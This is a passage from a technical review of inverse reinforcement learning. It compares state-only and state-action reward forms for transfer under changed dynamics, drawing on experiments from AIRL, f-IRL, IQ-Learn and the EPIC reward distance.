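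In one experiment, Villin and colleagues generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. In some sets the environments differed from one another about equally, and in others unevenly. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 new kernels. The table gives the largest loss in true return, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
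|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

When the environments differed evenly, almost all of the improvement came from using several of them, and choosing them carefully added little. Careful choice mattered much more in the uneven sets. In both columns, a reward learned in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's policy, so learning a reward does not by itself give an advantage when the dynamics change.

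The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a second experiment with 100 random mazes. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through the mazes reached with 100. The guarantee requires a warm-up, so it doesn't cover this result. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 demonstrations.

The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In such a maze, the demonstrator wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good. A person choosing mazes by hand would probably have rejected them.

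### The price for transition rewards

Two environments are rarely enough to identify a transition reward, because the observer can't detect reward being moved between next states if the average reward for each state and action stays the same in every observed environment. To rule this out, the observer needs, for each state and action, as many linearly independent next-state distributions as there are possible next states.

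For the two skippers, who behaved identically at even odds, a trip has two possible outcomes, so a second set of odds is enough. If the nets come back full 60% of the time, a trip is worth 0.6 × 11 − 0.4 × 9 = 3 to the skipper who fishes for a living, and she goes out on 95% of mornings. The one who enjoys being at sea still goes out on 73%. Measured against staying in, the first skipper's choices give

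0.5f + 0.5e = 1

0.6f + 0.4e = 3

so full nets are worth f = 11 and empty nets e = −9.

In larger problems, the observer needs at least as many environments as each action has outcomes, but that many may not be enough, because each new environment adds its own unknown state values. On the slippery grid with 16 cells and 4 actions, each action has three outcomes, which makes 192 unknown rewards. Potential shaping leaves 16 free numbers that can't be determined under any kernel, but they do no harm while γ stays the same. The observer measures 48 preferences in each environment, so she needs at least four environments to determine the other 176 numbers. If every action could lead to any of the 16 cells, she would need at least 21.

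### Small differences and changing rewards

Two kernels can satisfy the rank condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose that instead of swapping the levers, the second environment only makes each lever lead to the wrong room 1% of the time. The preference for lever a falls from u + 0.9D to u + 0.882D, so the observer finds D by dividing the difference between the two measured preferences by 0.018. With about 80,000 observed visits to S in each environment, each preference has a typical error of 0.01, and the error in D is about 0.8. With a full swap, the same amount of data gives an error of about 0.008. Matching that precision with the 1% slip would take 10,000 times as many visits.

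Cao and colleagues suggest checking the ratio of the linear system's largest singular value to its second smallest. (The smallest is always zero because of the constant.) If the ratio is large, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the reward. Villin and colleagues compare environments by the principal angles between each environment's set of undetectable reward changes. If an angle is small, some change that is undetectable in one environment is nearly undetectable in the other. This comparison follows a 2024 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour that gives sufficient conditions for transfer when the expert is known only through demonstrations.

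Choosing very different environments avoids this problem, but it makes it harder to believe that the reward stayed the same. A driver on an icy road may care more about comfort or less about arriving on time. Even if the person's preferences stay the same, the state-action reward changes with the kernel when the true reward depends on the next state, so demonstrations on the wet ramp and the icy one don't share a state-action reward.

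The demonstrator must also know that the environment has changed. If the agent that prefers room A hasn't noticed the swap, it will keep pulling lever a 86% of the time, and the observer will conclude that it likes the lever. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantees still hold for imperfect demonstrators, with an added error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal. With 16 states and 4 actions, the 33 spare equations may reveal such a mistake. In the three-state example with its two wirings, nothing would reveal it to the observer, because any pair of preferences has a solution for u and D.

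## Experiments comparing the forms

Few experiments change only the form of the learned reward. The main evidence still comes from the 2017 AIRL tests by Fu and colleagues, who compared a version with the reward term g(s) to one with g(s,a). The state-only version did far better when the dynamics changed and somewhat worse when they didn't.

### Random problems with 16 states

In the smallest test, Fu and colleagues drew transition matrices at random for problems with 16 states and 4 actions. The agent starts in state 1 and earns 1 for any action it takes in state 0, so the true reward depends only on the state. AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant with g(s), but returned a shaped version of the advantage with g(s,a).

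They then drew a new transition matrix and optimized both learned rewards under it. The state-only reward gave the same performance as the true reward. The state-action reward gave a policy only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

The theory predicts both outcomes. A random transition matrix almost never has a regular pattern that would leave a state-only reward undetermined. An agent that optimizes the advantage repeats its old policy. If the new matrix is unrelated to the old one, the old preferences between actions carry no information about where those actions now lead, so repeating the policy is on average no better than choosing actions at random.

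The proof that AIRL's two terms converge to the reward and the value assumes that each action in a given state leads to a single next state. If the random matrices allowed several next states per action, as the description suggests, then AIRL with g(s) found the right reward in a setting that the proof doesn't cover.

### A moved wall and a disabled ant

Two further tests use continuous states and actions. In the first, a point moves through a small two-dimensional maze to a goal. It has to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during testing. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forward. For the test, Fu and colleagues shrink and disable its two front legs, so it needs a new gait.

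The experiments compared AIRL with three alternatives. GAN-GCL is a related method whose discriminator judges whole trajectories instead of single steps. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) imitates the demonstrator without returning a usable reward, so its policy ran unchanged in the new environment. The third alternative was an agent trained on the true reward with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which shows what an agent could achieve if it knew the reward. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

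| Method | Learned reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | State-action | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| AIRL | State-action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State-only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL, policy moved unchanged | None | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO on the true reward | None | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, an agent trained on the reward from state-only AIRL does almost as well as one trained on the true reward. State-action AIRL scores about the same as the policy GAIL learned before the maze changed. Fu and colleagues report that an agent trained on the state-action reward follows the old path, which the wall now blocks. We would expect this behavior from a reward close to the advantage.

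State-only AIRL transfers less fully in the ant experiment. Its reward is the only learned one that gets the robot to move forward, which the robot does by turning to face the right way and crawling on its hind legs. But the robot scores only 41% of what it does with the true reward.

The GAN-GCL rows show that a state-only reward isn't enough for transfer by itself. Switching between reward forms changed its scores by less than 2 points in either task. GAN-GCL also learned poorly in most of the unchanged environments, so it probably never learned a reward worth transferring.

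### Do the true rewards include action costs?

These tests favor state-only rewards more strongly if the demonstrator's reward also depended on its actions, because a state-only learner would then have succeeded even though its assumption that reward depends only on state was false. Fu and colleagues don't give formulas for the true rewards in the continuous tasks. In Gym, a widely used library that contains versions of the same robots, the rewards do include a penalty on motor commands. The reward for Gym's half-cheetah (a flat, two-legged runner) is its forward speed minus 0.1 times the sum of its squared motor commands. For the ant, the penalty is 0.5 times that sum.

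If the disabled-ant task had such an action cost, it violated the premise of Theorem 5.1, yet state-only AIRL still transferred better than the alternatives. That would show that a state-only reward can tolerate a modest action cost. Part of the missing 185 points could also be due to the state-only agent having no reason to save effort, although incomplete training would explain the gap just as well. In the maze, the state-only reward scored so close to the true reward that any action cost must have made little difference.

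Neither task tests a preference for particular actions, even with a control cost. The control cost makes the ant run more efficiently but doesn't change where it goes, whereas the cost of the stiff lever made the agent avoid the room it preferred.

### When the environment stays the same

Fu and colleagues also tested the methods without any change in dynamics. Each method received 50 demonstrations and had to match the demonstrator in the same environment. Besides the ant and the half-cheetah, the tasks were balancing a pendulum and making a jointed swimmer move forward.

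| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL, state-action | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Demonstrator | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |
| Random policy | −654.5 | −108.1 | −11.5 | −988.4 |

State-only AIRL scores lower than state-action AIRL on all four tasks. On a scale where the random policy scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, state-action AIRL reaches 95% on the pendulum and state-only AIRL reaches 91%. In the same order, the scores are 82% and 73% on the ant, 99% and 97% on the swimmer, and 101% and 67% on the half-cheetah.

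Zeng and colleagues also found that the state-action form did better on all five of their robot tasks, so it did better in all nine comparisons across the two papers. If neither form had an advantage and the comparisons were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 512. They aren't independent, though, because some of the robots appear in both papers.

Control cost, which a state-only reward can't represent, could explain less than two thirds of the gap of 948 between the two forms on the half-cheetah, at least if Fu and colleagues used Gym's formula with episodes of 1,000 steps. The robot has six motors, and each command lies between −1 and 1, so the cost is at most 0.6 per step, or 600 per episode. The two agents' costs would differ by that much only if the state-only agent ran every motor at full power and the other agent used none.

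The form of the reward also affects how easily AIRL learns. With g(s,a), the discriminator can compare the learner's motor commands with the demonstrator's directly, whereas with g(s) it can compare them only through the states they lead to. This indirect comparison seems a more likely reason for slower or less accurate imitation, but the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

According to the appendix of the paper by Fu and colleagues, AIRL's reward term was also restricted to a linear function in the continuous tasks, while the shaping term was a neural network. A linear function of a motor command can favor pushing left over pushing right, but it can't penalize pushing hard in both directions. If the state-action version used this design with raw commands as inputs, its reward term couldn't represent the control cost either.

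### Other state-only methods on the ant

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) repeated the disabled-ant test with different state-only methods. They argue that the reward f-IRL learns is more useful than a discriminator because it can train a new agent from scratch. f-IRL trains an agent on its current reward, compares how often the agent and the demonstrator visit each state, and adjusts the reward to bring those frequencies closer, repeating these steps until the frequencies match.

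| Method | Score on the disabled ant |
|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL, state-only | 145.5 |
| f-IRL, state-only | 141.1 |
| AIRL, state-only (figure from Fu and colleagues) | 130.3 |
| True reward | 315.5 |

Three state-only methods reached similar scores, so the transfer result doesn't depend on AIRL's discriminator. But all three stayed below half the true reward's score. Ni and colleagues didn't test a state-action reward, so their experiment can't show whether the reward's form made the difference. Their paper also lists −29.9 as the score of GAIL's old policy on the ant, but Fu and colleagues report that figure for the maze and −58.8 for the ant.

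The small differences in the table don't reliably rank the methods. The AIRL figure comes from another laboratory. The figure for the true reward matches Fu and colleagues' result with TRPO, whereas Ni and colleagues trained their own agents with soft actor-critic (SAC). Their paper also gives the number of demonstrations as 16 in one place and 32 in another. f-IRL's best run with up to 50 demonstrations reached 232.5, but that isn't comparable with another method's average.

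Ni and colleagues also tested whether state-only rewards work in unchanged environments. They learned each reward from a single demonstration, trained a new agent on it from scratch, and scored that agent with the true reward. The table shows each agent's score as a share of the demonstrator's.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL, state-only | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
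| f-IRL, state-only | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

f-IRL matched the demonstrator on the half-cheetah, the task where state-only AIRL had done worst. A state-only reward can therefore be good enough for this robot, and AIRL's low score probably reflects how AIRL learns. The comparison isn't exact, because the demonstrator in this version scored about 12,400. A control cost of at most 600 is then under 5% of the score, so ignoring it does little harm.

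The control penalty matters more for the ant. It has eight motors, so the penalty in Gym's formula can reach 4,000 per episode, and the demonstrator scored about 5,900. Both methods got their lowest results on this task. That would fit a state-only learner that wastes effort, but the ant is also the hardest of the four robots to control, and neither method has a state-action version to compare with.

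### Does the training algorithm matter more than the form?

Ni and colleagues couldn't reproduce AIRL's score on the disabled ant. Their version of AIRL did even worse in unchanged environments. With 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations, it reached 19% of the demonstrator's score on the half-cheetah and at most 1% on the hopper, the walker and the ant. They report that extensive tuning didn't help.

Fu and colleagues trained their agents with TRPO, while Ni and colleagues used SAC. Both groups used a state-only reward but got completely different results, so the failed reproduction fits the view of Zhang and co-authors that SAC causes AIRL's poor transfer.

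However, Ni and colleagues changed more than the optimizer. They used larger networks, including one for the reward term, which was linear in the original. They also used different versions of the robots and far fewer demonstrations. SAC worked well with f-IRL and maximum-entropy IRL, so it doesn't generally prevent an agent from learning a good state-only reward. If SAC is the cause, the problem is how it interacts with AIRL's discriminator.

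A low transfer score has at least two possible causes. The learned reward may have absorbed shaping, or training may have stopped far from any reward that explains the behavior. Training a new agent on the learned reward in the original environment helps distinguish the two. If that agent also performs poorly, the low transfer score is little evidence about the form of the reward.

DARL, a method by Luo and colleagues, keeps some information about actions in its reward. It scored higher than other adversarial methods on four robots with changed dynamics, which is evidence against the claim that only state-only rewards can transfer. But DARL also combines discriminators from different stages of training, which could improve a state-only reward as well. An experiment to isolate the effect of the reward's form would have to combine discriminators in the same way for both kinds of reward.

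### Leaving actions out of the data

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, take a different approach that avoids adversarial training. They learn a single Q function, from which both the policy and the reward follow. Given Q and V, the reward for a step is

r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s')

and averaging it over next states gives a state-action reward.

One state-only variant takes the states from the demonstrations but replaces the demonstrator's actions with those the learner would choose there. The learned reward can vary with the action during training. Once the policy stops changing, the reward depends only on how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each state, so it becomes a state-only reward.

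On the hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the usual version scored 3,546 with one demonstration and the state-only variant scored 2,507. With ten demonstrations, most of this gap disappeared, and the scores were 3,529 and 3,465. The demonstrator scored about 3,533.

The paper reports the same pattern for the variant on two simpler tasks. With ten demonstrations instead of one, its score rose from 452 to 485 in a pole-balancing task and from 20 to 220 in a spacecraft-landing task.

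The state-only variant has a narrower reward than the usual one and is also trained without the demonstrator's actions. Its lower score with one demonstration may come mainly from the missing actions. A fairer test of the reward's form would train both variants with the actions and restrict only the state-only variant's reward.

Garg and colleagues also tested new starting positions and new goals, but they didn't compare the two forms of the reward in these tests. They acknowledge as a limitation that their rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, which makes transfer difficult.

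### Comparing the rewards themselves

In simulations, where the true reward is known, researchers can also compare it directly with the learned reward. Garg and colleagues found that the correlation between the two was 0.99 for the pole-balancing task and the hopper, 0.92 for the spacecraft, 0.86 for the half-cheetah and 0.67 for the video game Pong.

High correlations in the training environment don't show that a reward will transfer. In the three-state example, an episode starts in S and ends after a visit to a room. Under the state explanation, each pull of lever a adds 1 to the episode's total reward, because it leads to room A. Under the action explanation, it adds 0.9. Pulls of lever b subtract the same amounts, so the two totals have a correlation of exactly 1. Swapping the levers' destinations changes the correlation to −1.

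A better comparison has to ignore harmless shaping and still notice the harmful kind. In 2021, Gleave and co-workers proposed the EPIC distance (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) for this purpose. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s with a randomly chosen action and arriving in a randomly chosen next state, and let m̄ be the average of m over all states. The first step is to replace each reward by

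C(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γm(s') − m(s) − γm̄

This adds potential shaping with the reward's own averages as the potential. If r already contains potential shaping, the new terms cancel it, so two rewards that differ only by potential shaping give the same C. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two versions of C over some chosen set of transitions. The distance is

√((1 − ρ)/2)

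It is 0 if the two versions agree up to a constant and a positive scale, and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The next table applies this to the state and action explanations. Suppose both levers are also in the rooms, so that every state has the same actions. In the rooms, the levers lead back to S and have no reward of their own. The averages weight all states and levers equally. For the state explanation, C is then 0.9 times the reward of the room the agent enters, and for the action explanation, C is the reward for the lever.

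| Transitions in the comparison | Correlation | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Those possible under the original wiring | 1 | 0 |
| Every combination of state, lever and next state | 0 | 0.71 |
| Those possible after the swap | −1 | 1 |

Over the original transitions, the distance between the two rewards is 0, although one of them will lead the agent to the wrong room after the swap. The distance becomes useful when the comparison includes transitions absent from training. A researcher who knows how the environment will change can use the new environment's transitions. Otherwise, including every combination of state, action and next state reveals that the two rewards differ, but it also includes transitions that no real environment would produce.

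### What the benchmarks leave untested

Only the AIRL paper directly compares the two forms under changed dynamics, using one set of random problems, one maze and one robot, an ant. The two forms differ by 172 points on the ant, which is a large difference, but Fu and colleagues report only averages over five runs, not how much the runs varied. They chose their settings by grid search but don't say which score they used to choose them. If they used scores from the changed environments, the results may be too optimistic.

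More recent work hasn't filled the gap. For example, Villin and colleagues didn't compare their state-action rewards with a state-only reward in their 2026 experiments.

The tasks favor state-only learners, which is a bigger problem than the small number of runs. Reaching a goal and running forward are preferences about states, so a state-only learner starts with a correct assumption, while a state-action learner has to find the same answer among many others that fit the data. In the three-state example, the state-only learner does better after the swap if the demonstrator likes room A, but a learner that returns the advantage does better if the demonstrator likes lever a.

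The maze and the ant resemble the case of room A. An experiment resembling the case of lever a would need a demonstrator whose choices change because some actions are penalized. For example, the true reward could penalize moving the ant's front legs so heavily that the ant prefers a slower gait with its hind legs. During testing, the experimenter could weaken the hind legs, so that running fast requires even more use of the front ones. A state-only reward for speed might then lead the ant to use its front legs despite the penalty, while a reward that had captured the penalty would lead it to settle for a lower speed.

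Experimenters could also keep the existing tasks and increase the control cost. Multiplying the half-cheetah's cost by 10 would raise its maximum from 600 to 6,000 points per episode, about half of what the demonstrator in Ni and colleagues' experiments earned. They could repeat the test with several costs and both reward forms to find how large an action cost must be before the state-only reward transfers worse than the state-action one.
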